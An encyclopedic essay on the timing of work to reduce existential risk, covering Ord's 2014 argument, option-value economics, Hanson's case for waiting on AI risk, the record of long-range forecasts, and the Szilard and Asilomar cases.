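# The Timing of Work to Reduce Existential Risk

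## What the question of timing asks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) describes these as risks that "threaten the entire future of humanity". The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Existential risk* gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example that does not involve extinction. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would not meet the definition if the survivors could rebuild. Commonly proposed examples include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence.

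People who want to reduce existential risk expect the effort to last for decades, and an hour of the same work may do far more good in one decade than in another. The question of timing is when they should do each kind of work.

Direct work addresses a specific danger, for example by tracking asteroids, designing a faster vaccine or devising a technique that keeps an AI system under human control. Preparatory work makes later direct work better or more plentiful. It includes comparing several dangers before choosing one, sending a group member to take a doctorate, and recruiting. Much of the literature calls direct work object-level and preparatory work meta-level.

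Preparatory work often produces general-purpose resources, meaning money, people, influence and skills that people can use against whichever danger proves most important. Savings and a government minister's support are general-purpose in this sense, while a laboratory equipped to study a single virus is much less so.

### Ord's essay of 2014

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done, and what people should therefore do now. Ord was a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre Bostrom founded in 2005, partly to study existential risk. The Global Priorities Project, another Oxford group, also published the essay.

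Ord describes five effects, and only nearsightedness favours delay, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and what would help. The other four favour an early start. Course setting means finding a better direction for a long effort and switching to it, which helps more when more of the effort remains. Self-improvement is a lasting gain in the capacity of a person or an organisation, so it gives more years of use if it comes early. Growth uses labour now to obtain more labour later, through investment, fundraising or recruitment. Serial depth is the number and length of the steps in a task that people must finish one after another, and a task with many such steps needs an early start even if many people join at the end.

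Ord concludes from these that preparatory work has the advantage early and direct work has it late. He wanted more course setting, self-improvement and growth in the decade after 2014, with research on specific dangers taking a larger share in later decades. Direct research still has some value early, as does recruiting near the end, but each kind of work has a period when it does relatively best, and a group gains by shifting work towards that period. Ord thought good career advice might change in the same order, from recruiting and course setting, to building flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

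The conclusion depends on a long horizon. Ord took his dates for AI from his own institute's survey of 174 experts. The median respondent gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among respondents from the field's "Top 100" researchers was 2050. He took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Over that period, nearsightedness is severe and growth has a long time to compound. If the experts had answered "in five years", the same reasoning would have put 2014 close to the stage for direct work.

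Ord also finds it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If both figures are relative to one hour of late direct work, the two uses of an hour in 2014 differ in value a hundredfold. He doesn't derive either figure. He says he has described the effects only qualitatively, and he hopes others will build quantitative models.

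Ord allows exceptions. Some early direct research may be necessary to find out whether a danger is credible, to win the subject academic respect, or to give a young movement something concrete to gather around. He fits these cases into his thesis by saying that such research is worth doing early because of its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. But if every useful piece of early direct research counts as preparation, the thesis can hardly be wrong. To keep it meaningful, one has to ask how much of a given project's value would remain if it persuaded nobody and redirected nothing. Ord's claim is then that this remaining value is usually small when the danger is far away.

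In a later addition to the copy on the institute's website, Ord writes that the danger may arrive sooner than expected, which is another reason for early direct work. He credits this point to the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. In January 2026, a curator of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, shared the essay again and asked whether the movement had divided its effort well.

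### Why labour differs from money

Donors also face a question of timing, and the discussion of it is older and larger. In *When should an effective altruist donate*, William MacAskill writes that a donor can give as soon as she has the money, save it and give a larger sum later, or take out a loan to give more now and less in future. Large foundations face the same choice. MacAskill's example is Good Ventures, which was saving the large majority of its capital for later even though it was trying to spend it down quickly.

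A donor can save money to give later, and it usually grows in the meantime. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, an interview with an economist by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, assumes growth of 5% a year. At that rate, $1,000 becomes about $4,300 in thirty years and well over $100,000 in a hundred. The donor has one budget for all those years and can spend it in any of them.

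Labour does not keep. The silk weaver William Longson observed that a day's labour which finds no buyer that day is "lost to the labourer and to the whole community", a remark that Angry Bear's *Labor as a Common Pool Resource* (2021), a post on an economics blog, takes up. Longson's concern was bargaining: workers who cannot store what they sell are in a poor position to hold out for a better price. The same fact governs the timing of work against a distant danger. A full-time worker has perhaps 2,000 hours this year and another 2,000 next year, and she can neither carry this year's hours forward nor borrow next year's. She has a separate budget for every year of her career. (Rest is a partial exception, since a worker who burns out loses later hours as well.)

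So comparing the value of work now and later may settle the matter for a donor, but not for a worker. Suppose an hour of direct research today is worth a tenth of an hour done close to the danger. A donor paying for that research would have a strong reason to wait. The worker will have her later hours whether or not she works today, so she only needs to compare research with other uses of today's hour. If two hours of recruiting now bring in one extra hour of late direct work, an hour of recruiting is worth half a late hour, five times as much as an hour of research. If it takes twenty hours of recruiting, each is worth only a twentieth of a late hour, and she should do the research even though it is poorly aimed. Nearsightedness is therefore not enough to show that anyone should put off direct work unless there is also a better use for the hour.

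A worker could use the hour in several other ways, most of which preserve its value for later. She can earn money, which is then subject to the same considerations as any other money. She can learn a skill, recruit people who will work later than she does, or gain knowledge. *Some thoughts on Patient Longtermism*, a forum post on what can store the power to do good, ranks knowledge first because knowledge gained now leads to better questions and better tools for learning more. All of these can lose value. Skills fade without practice, recruits drift away, and money saved for thirty years cannot hire experts whom nobody has trained. The worker may also turn to another problem, such as a disease that is killing people this year. This stores nothing for use against the distant danger, but it does good at once, and it may be the best use of the hour for someone with no talent for recruiting and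 little left to learn.

### One worker, a community, and the scenarios to aim at

Suppose 100 people work full time against a danger thirty years away. If the group stays the same size, it completes 3,000 working years before the danger arrives. If it grows by 10% a year, it has 110 members in the second year and nearly 1,600 in the thirtieth, and completes about 16,400 working years in total. Roughly two-thirds of these fall in the last ten years and 0.6% in the first year.

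Thirty years is the middle of Ord's range for AI. Ten per cent is the low end of the "double digit percentage growth" he thought recruitment could bring. He expected growth to level off once the people easiest to reach had joined, so assuming that it continues at ten per cent for thirty years is generous. The hours spent recruiting must also be subtracted from the total.

With the group in view, it is possible to separate three choices that discussions of timing often run together.

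One question is when a single person should do direct work. A member of the group who is forty now will be seventy when the danger arrives, so she cannot save all her direct work for the final years, even if it would count most then. Her answer depends on how much she still has to learn and what she is good at. 80,000 Hours' *Should you wait to make a difference?* gives different answers for money and for time, as Longson's remark would lead one to expect. People who are very unsure where to give can leave their money in a fund, but those who are very unsure which problem to work on cannot store their hours this way, and the article advises them to build flexible skills, such as management or marketing. In July 2014 a reader replying to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that talent matters too. An outstanding AI researcher, in this reader's view, should probably do direct work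 regardless of the general schedule, and an outstanding evangelist should build the movement.

Ord's essay is mainly about a separate question, which is how a community should spread its work over time: how many of the 100 should do direct work this year, how many next year, and so on for thirty years. In *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations*, Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2020), points out that the options are more continuous than "now or later", since one can commit any share of one's resources in each period. Unlike its individual members, a community can also put most of its direct work into the final decade, because people who are still at school today will be there to do it.

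Knowing how a group should divide its work doesn't settle what each member should do, or vice versa. Suppose a group of 100 should have 20 people on direct work and 80 on preparation this year. That tells a chemist in the group little about which she should do, because her choice depends on what the other 99 are doing. Training first and contributing later may be sound advice for any twenty-five-year-old considered alone. But if all 100 members are twenty-five and all follow it, the group will do no direct work for years, and it may miss early findings that would have shown whether it was training for the right thing.

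The remaining choice is which scenarios present work should aim at. A group faces this choice when it does not know the date of a danger, or when it faces several dangers with different dates. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* uses climate change as an illustration. If the climate does enormous damage within the next decade, unforeseen feedback effects will probably be the cause, whereas over a longer period the accumulated warming from industrial emissions matters more. The two scenarios call for different preparations, and people can begin either today. For AI, Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) lists projects that become useful only after some years, such as founding a research field, writing a book or climbing the ranks of a government department. Starting one of these now and drafting an emergency plan this month are both early work, but the project prepares for a late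 scenario and the plan for a danger that might come next year.

Nearsightedness affects both when the community should work and which scenarios it should work on, in ways that look opposed. For a single danger thirty years off, it is a reason to leave direct work until later. When one danger may come in three years and another in thirty, it is a reason to aim today's direct work at the nearer one, because workers can better see what would help. The EA Forum entry adds that only people alive now can act against the near danger, while others will be able to work on the distant one. It also notes that the later dangers may be larger and that building capacity now could increase the total effort against them, so it recommends a mixture.

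People make mistakes when they treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, was responding to people who had made this mistake about donations. They accepted "patient longtermism", roughly the view that those who care about the far future should build up resources for later use, and concluded that they should save their donations. Cotton-Barratt replied that a gift is spending for the donor but mostly investment for the community, because it funds research, training, books and recruitment in the hope of a larger return later. A patient donor may therefore have good reason to give this year. A worker with the same patient view cannot save her hours for later, so she still has to decide whether to spend this year training, recruiting, earning or doing research.

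## Nearsightedness: why work on a distant danger is often badly aimed

To illustrate nearsightedness, Ord imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. Another danger may turn out to matter more. Even if she is right about AI, she may have chosen the wrong part of the problem, or laws on AI research may do more good than technical work. Mainstream AI researchers might have solved her problem anyway, and later researchers, with better tools, may be able to do the same work much faster. Ord accepts that she couldn't have known the future, but thinks she left more to luck than she had to.

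Early direct work can therefore lose value because it addresses the wrong danger, takes the wrong approach, would have been done by others anyway, or would have been easier with later tools. Ord attributes all four losses to nearsightedness, although seeing the danger clearly would not prevent all of them. Suppose astronomers knew today that an asteroid would strike in 2080, and knew how to deflect it. An engineer who began designing the spacecraft this year might still find in 2070 that a space agency had built a better one without her, with engines that did not exist when she started.

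### The relevance factor

The four losses combine into a relevance factor, which is the value of work done now as a fraction of its value if done when the danger is close. A hypothetical research project on a danger thirty years away might have a 0.6 chance of addressing a danger that turns out to matter, a 0.5 chance of taking a useful approach, and a 0.6 chance of being something nobody else would have done in time. If today's tools are half as productive as those available in thirty years, the relevance factor is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, so an hour of this research is worth about five minutes of the same research done later.

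That is close to Ord's guess that early specific research may have less than a tenth of its later value. Reaching a tenth doesn't require extreme assumptions, since four equal losses are enough if each leaves 56% of the value. But the result is sensitive to the four figures. Adding 0.2 to each gives 0.31, and Ord's reasons fit that number about as well. A record of past forecasts could narrow the range for the choice of danger, but Ord doesn't use one.

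Late work can be badly aimed too. If a project done close to the danger has a 0.9 chance of avoiding each of the first three losses, its value is 0.73 of the ideal, and the early project is worth 0.12 times as much as the late one instead of 0.09 times.

The four figures are also not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the future will look much as people now expect. If it does, the project has a 0.9 chance of addressing the right danger and a 0.8 chance of taking the right approach. If it doesn't, the chances are 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, but the chance of getting both right is 0.39 rather than the 0.30 that independence would give, because both are more likely when the future is as expected. This raises the relevance factor from 0.09 to about 0.12.

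Duplication has the opposite effect. Once people can see that a danger is real and that an approach works, money and researchers arrive, so the best-aimed projects are often ones that others would have done anyway. If a project with the right danger and the right approach has only a 0.4 chance of not being duplicated, the factor falls back to just under 0.08. Better tools make duplication more likely, because an easier problem attracts more people.

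The calculation also treats the first three losses as all or nothing, which overstates them. Work on the wrong danger may produce a method that helps with the right one. Doing work now that others would have done in 2040 may free them to do something else that year. A tenth is a reasonable guess for an average research project thirty years ahead of its danger, but individual projects will fall far above and below it.

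### When waiting pays

Economists have studied a similar choice: whether to take an irreversible step now or wait and learn more. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) presents the model in its simplest form.

The owner of a tract of land can develop it or preserve it in each of two periods, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period she learns how much the land is worth developed (D) and preserved (P). If she has held off until then, she can choose the better use, so her expected benefit in the second period is E[max(D, P)], where E stands for the expected value. If she had to choose in advance, she could only pick the use with the better average, which gives max(E[D], E[P]). The difference is the quasi-option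 value:

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is never negative, because someone who learns the facts before choosing does at least as well on average as someone who doesn't.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar result for business investment in a 1994 book, and Fisher shows that the two models have the same form. They consider a firm that can build a factory now or later. In an invented example, the factory costs 1,000 and produces one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 this year, and from next year the price will permanently be either 150 or 50, with each equally likely. At 10% interest, building now brings in revenue worth 1,100 on average, a profit of 100, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours building. But a firm that waits a year can choose to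 build only if the price has risen. It then makes a profit of 650 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth about 295 in today's money.

Waiting gives us time to learn, but the delay can also cause losses. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures only the value of learning, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value also subtracts the cost of delay. In the factory example, the learning is worth about 205 and the year's delay costs about 9. The loss from delaying work on an existential risk may be far larger.

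Fisher also points out that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. So the argument applies to work on a distant danger only if the group cannot recover effort spent on the wrong thing and the information arrives whether or not the group does the work.

Suppose ten people face two equally likely dangers, only one of which will turn out to be real. They can form only one specialist team, and people trained for one danger cannot switch to the other. A team that starts now on the right danger does 100 units of good, and a team that starts five years later does 80. If the ten choose a danger now, they can expect 50 units. If everyone will know in five years which danger is real, they do better to wait and get 80.

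| Assumption | Expected good if they start now | Expected good if they wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists cannot switch, and the answer arrives by itself | 50 | 80 |
| Specialists can switch after five years, and then do 70 units | 85 | 80 |
| Specialists cannot switch, and the evidence in five years has a 60% chance of pointing to the right danger | 50 | 48 |
| Specialists cannot switch, and nobody learns anything without doing the work | 50 | 40 |

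The last row describes the most serious problem with the case for waiting. The reader who raised the question of talent with Ord in July 2014 also argued that concrete research teaches things that no amount of theorising would, and compared it to a style of software development in which programmers try something, see how it works, and then decide what to do next. If people learn about a danger this way, a group that waits five years will start five years later without knowing any more than it does now.

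A few early researchers may be enough to solve this problem. Suppose one of the ten researchers starts now on each of the two dangers, and their work shows within five years which danger is real. The other eight then train for it. If the good done is proportional to the number of people, the eight contribute 64 units and the researcher who began on the right danger contributes 10, for a total of 74. This is much better than committing everyone or having everyone wait. It also provides a rough size for Ord's exception for early research into whether a danger is credible, since a fifth of the group is enough here.

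We can learn some of what we need to know about most real dangers by waiting, but the rest takes work. AI companies will build new systems whether or not anyone studies their safety, so people who wait will learn what those systems look like without doing any research. They won't learn whether a method of controlling the systems works unless somebody tries it. Similarly, an asteroid's orbit stays unknown until somebody tracks it.

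### General-purpose resources

The first condition, that effort is unrecoverable, depends on what the effort produces. The OECD traces some irreversibility to "dedicated" investment, meaning equipment, such as a fishing fleet, that has one use and is hard to convert to another. Specialist training against one danger is dedicated in the same sense, unlike general-purpose resources.

Ord calls general-purpose resources "especially resistant" to nearsightedness for this reason. In the example of the two dangers, suppose the ten could instead learn general skills that are 70% as effective as specialist skills against either danger. They would do 70 units of good whichever danger was real, compared with an expected 50 if they specialised at once. General training is better if it is more than half as effective as specialist training, or more than a fifth as effective when there are five equally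 likely dangers. But if the group were 80% sure which of two dangers was real, general training would have to be more than 80% as effective. Its advantage shrinks as people become surer which danger is real, which is one reason for a group to move from general-purpose resources to direct work over time.

This resistance has limits. Ord's examples include political influence, but a good reputation in a health ministry may be of little use if the danger turns out to be the defence ministry's responsibility. Advocates who joined because of one danger may not follow the group to another. General-purpose resources also avoid only some of the four losses. Money is useful against many dangers and with many approaches, but it can still arrive after governments have funded everything worth funding.

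Nearsightedness also doesn't imply that a group should save all its direct work for the last year. If the relevance factor rises steadily from 0.1 to 1 over thirty years, it grows by about 8% a year, and that gain has to justify each year of waiting. People may learn most of what they need well before the end. If the factor has already reached 0.9 five years before the danger, further waiting can add at most a ninth to the value of an hour, and there is no longer time for a six-year project. Ord thinks it obvious that nobody should save research labour until the last possible year.

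The last year is also hard to recognise. In Arrow and Fisher's model, a landowner who waits can always develop the land later. If a group delays work on an existential risk, the danger may arrive before it starts, making the delay irreversible.

### The case for waiting on AI

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, as Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* reports. He granted that overpopulation might be a serious problem there in hundreds of years, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now" (quoted in a forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*). He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take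 Your Job* (Higginbotham 2016).

Ng was claiming that the relevance factor for work on dangerous AI was close to zero. He thought such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and if so, the claim is plausible. His comparison also depends on the danger growing slowly. Mars would take generations to become overpopulated, and the settlers could start work on the problem when they saw it developing. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous within decades, or expects the danger to grow quickly once it appears, has no reason to accept the comparison.

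*AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog essay, quotes an article that used Ng's views to suggest that people who build AI find the fears of outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking absurd. But Ng's remark about Mars was about timing, and he allowed that the problem might one day be real. His later *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* calls fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". That claim is about how likely the danger is, and if true, it counts against working on the danger at any date.

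Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a more detailed case in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. He agreed that AI would at some point deserve a fair amount of effort. But he argued that working far ahead of a problem requires a special reason, because people will know more later and resources they save now will have grown. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction.

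Ord wanted people to spend the early years building up a field, but Hanson thought even this was premature for AI. In his view, people should start building a field when the time left until they need it roughly matches the time it takes to build. If a field takes twenty years to build, this rule favours starting almost at once on a danger 25 years away, and waiting about eighty years on a danger a century away. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century off and perhaps several. Bergal, one of his interviewers in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (2019), thought these dates explained much of Hanson's disagreement with people who work on AI risk. Applied to Ord's dates, Hanson's rule would support much of Ord's advice.

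His other main argument, which does not depend on dates, is that most useful work on a technology's problems deals with particular faults in particular systems. Engineers at a nuclear plant study accidents that have never happened, he told AI Impacts, but they start from a design and ask what would follow if a certain pipe burst or strut broke. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he again wrote that detailed knowledge had usually been the key to controlling past systems. He added that money invested now would pay for more analysis later, which is advice for donors rather than researchers.

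Hanson wanted some effort to continue, because there must always be somebody who knows the subject well enough to judge whether the time has come. He thought ten people might be enough, and a hundred probably would be. He also suggested a system for tracking progress in AI that would tell others when to begin. A group that waits needs some such system, since information that arrives by itself is useless if nobody is watching for it.

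*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a reply posted online, accepts that there will be far more safety work to do once people are building the systems, but disputes that there is little to do before then. It lists open problems that its author does not expect AI progress to make much easier. One is defining what it would mean for an AI to limit its impact on the world, precisely enough for an engineer to design to. If the author is right, these problems will not be solved unless people work on them, and waiting fails the test in the last row of the table.

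According to the reply, seeing a fault may also not be enough to fix it. AI systems might cause worse accidents every year for a decade or two while every proposed remedy fails or makes the systems less useful. If advanced AI takes N years to build and making it safe takes N + 5, people who wait for concrete systems will be too late even if progress is gradual. This objection is good only if researchers can do much of the safety work before the systems exist, which Hanson doubts. The two sides disagree about how much of the work needs a real system to study, and the answer may differ from problem to problem.

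Hanson did accept one strong reason to start early. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that a single AI might improve itself so fast that nobody could influence it afterwards, a scenario known as "foom". If that could happen without warning, Hanson said, people would have to work in advance. Even with an average wait of two centuries, the chance would be about one in 200 each year, which he conceded was high enough to act on. But he thought the scenario unlikely, because innovation usually comes in many small steps. As evidence, he cited the fairly smooth rise in the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800. He also noted that academic citations in every field are spread over many papers, with only a small share going to the most cited.

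*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* challenges Hanson's evidence from citations with the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a mathematical problem that stood for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Nobody had known how close a proof was. Citations in mathematics follow the same pattern as in other fields, so the pattern cannot rule out sudden advances. The example weakens Hanson's evidence, but one case does not show that AI will develop in the same way.

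Hanson's last worry was that early warnings would make later ones less credible. He said that enthusiasts for space colonisation had been announcing for fifty years that its time had come, and the public had learned to ignore them. The reply is that most writing on AI safety includes the caveat that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. But Hanson's complaint was mostly about publicity. He thought a hundred experts could give measured warnings without losing credibility, as long as 100,000 fans did not repeat the warnings more loudly.

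## How well distant dangers have been foreseen

Ord's guess that early research on a specific danger has less than a tenth of its later value depends on how poorly people foresee distant dangers. Someone who starts early has to foresee whether the danger is real, when it will come, and what would help against it, and may be right about only some of these. Seismologists know that large earthquakes will strike certain faults and that stronger buildings save lives, but they can't say in which decade the next one will come. A doctor may know that a patient has a fatal disease and roughly how long he will live, but have no treatment. So a figure for the accuracy of long-range forecasts is useful only if we know which of these the forecasters were predicting.

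### Records of long-range forecasts

Good records of long-range forecasts are scarce. Luke Muehlhauser, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead, to learn how far his colleagues should trust their own. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident. And the forecasts usually came with no simple method for comparison, such as extending the current trend, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters had chosen easy questions.

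Muehlhauser thought these problems affected even the most encouraging result, from two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Their five sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They counted a technology as available if a working system anywhere in the world had passed qualification tests, been offered for sale or been put into use. The average score was 0.76, with forecasts about information, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaging 0.87 and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaging 0.65.

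The score of 0.76 is hard to judge. The list includes one forecast that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons, and another that a combat aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft. A pair of opposing forecasts will score about half without any foresight. Armies also pay for research into weapons they expect to need, so some forecasts may have come true because people acted on them.

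A deeper limitation, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count the technologies that nobody predicted. If forecasters name four technologies and three arrive, they score 0.75. If ten other important technologies arrived in the same period, they foresaw only three out of thirteen. For someone choosing which danger to work on, overlooking a danger entirely could be the worst mistake. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti again put the accuracy at "76% or better".

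Their score mostly measures how well they predicted whether a technology would exist. It is only weak evidence of how well they predicted when, because a technology that arrived fifteen years early counted as a success. Civilian forecasts of the same kind did worse. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had said in 1967 were very likely by 2000. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, although about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct. Albright suggested that computers were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

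People who have to name a date do much worse. Fye and coworkers (2013), as summarised by Kott and Perconti, counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time ahead. An event forecast for 20 years away, for example, had to happen after 14 to 26 years. Between 38% and 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more did. Events that never happened also counted as failures, so these figures combine mistakes about whether an event would happen with mistakes about when. Fye and coworkers excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their results do not cover the 25 to 35 years that Ord had in mind for AI.

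The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of the problems Muehlhauser describes by asking precise questions and collecting probabilities. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, report on forecasts Tetlock gathered in 1988 and 1997 and could not fully score until 2022. He asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked how likely 40 possible border changes and secessions were.

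Tetlock and colleagues scored each answer by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and generalists 0.057. The specialists did not do better simply by raising more alarms, since events they gave a probability above 50% failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. Errors grew with distance in time on both subjects, but two and a half times as fast for borders.

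This is the best evidence that some people can foresee some dangers 25 years ahead, but the conditions were favourable. The forecasters worked from a list of plausible candidates, and the weapon was already more than forty years old. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

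In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and generalists put it at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. But when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the answers for imagined histories in which a nuclear war did break out, the specialists scored worse. When a catastrophe is rare, we can't tell from the one history we have whose probability was closer to the truth.

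Disagreements about whether an existential risk is real are therefore hard to settle. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on short-range questions, to discuss threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much.

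None of these researchers tested whether people can foresee what would help. An officer who correctly expected swarms of armed drones could still have chosen a useless defence against them. Kott and Perconti came closest with a second count, which found that 72 of the 81 forecasts pointed to areas where research had advanced and was still being funded. But a popular line of research may never lead to anything that works.

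Even if 0.76 were used instead of 0.6 as the chance that an early project addresses the right danger, the relevance factor calculated earlier would rise only from 0.09 to 0.11. The factor depends just as much on the chance of taking a useful approach, and the available evidence on that is what happened to people who acted early.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled to England from the Nazis, began looking for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if an atom struck by one particle could emit two, each of those could strike another atom and the reaction would multiply. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart 1976), Szilard patented the idea and warned the British government of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The patent dates from 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear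 weapon. By 1936 he had persuaded the government to keep it secret, according to AI Impacts.

Szilard was right that the danger was real, at a time when leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable. But they were right that the mechanisms he then had in mind would not work. He spent years studying one element after another and had not reached uranium when he learned, in January 1939, that other scientists had split it. Nobody yet knew how to build a bomb. In the spring of 1939, physicists in Paris assumed that a bomb would take tons of natural uranium and was many years away. No one had seriously considered isolating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235, and no one had discovered plutonium. The two bombs that the United States dropped six years later used these materials.

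Szilard's remedy, secrecy, did not depend on any of these details. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected people to consider action premature until it was too late. Few physicists were interested. Many found secrecy alien to science, and some suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

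In 1939 Szilard tried again with almost the same plan, this time with war close and fission already discovered. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the idea, but he agreed to delay a paper. The editor of the main American physics journal cooperated, and two prominent British physicists promised support. The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, would not hold back his group's next paper. The group had already published the news that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and the new paper reported how many. Several governments started nuclear weapons programmes after reading it.

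Katja Grace, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied whether Szilard's efforts had helped. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, credits him with keeping many sensitive results out of print and encouraging others to do the same. Physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete in 1940, and Weart lists the discovery that a reactor can produce plutonium among the findings that stayed unpublished. Grace concluded that Szilard had probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. The patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt, who set up an advisory committee on uranium, but the committee does not seem to be why the American programme later sped up.

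Most of what Szilard achieved therefore came in the last six of the 11 years. The first five were useful mainly as preparation, since by 1939 nobody else had been thinking about the problem for that long. He had gained few allies by then, which seems to be why he failed to get the agreement with Paris. Joliot's group found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American had written to them. If so, an hour of recruiting in 1935 would have been worth more than an hour in the laboratory, which fits Ord's general argument.

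### The Asilomar conference

The scientists who met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 were addressing a much more immediate danger. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg had combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. He planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium, but stopped after a colleague objected. In 1973 researchers announced a much easier method, which could combine the DNA of any two organisms. Berg and others then feared that a laboratory might accidentally release a new disease-causing organism, such as a gut bacterium that caused cancer.

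*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) describes the response. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to stop some of these experiments, and everyone did. The conference ended the pause and recommended stricter safety precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health required the scientists it funded to follow these precautions, and companies followed them voluntarily.

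Grace looked for signs that the participants at Asilomar were preparing for dangers fifteen or more years away, and found almost none. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that they had spent little time on dangers more than five years off. The experiments were ready to run, so the participants did not have to guess when the danger would come, but they still could not tell whether it was real. The research turned out to be fairly safe, and scientists disagree about whether the participants should have known. Grace points out that a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions, so the organisers may have been right to act. But the case shows that people can be unsure about a danger even when it is near. Over the following years, people learned by doing the experiments and relaxed the rules as they learned.

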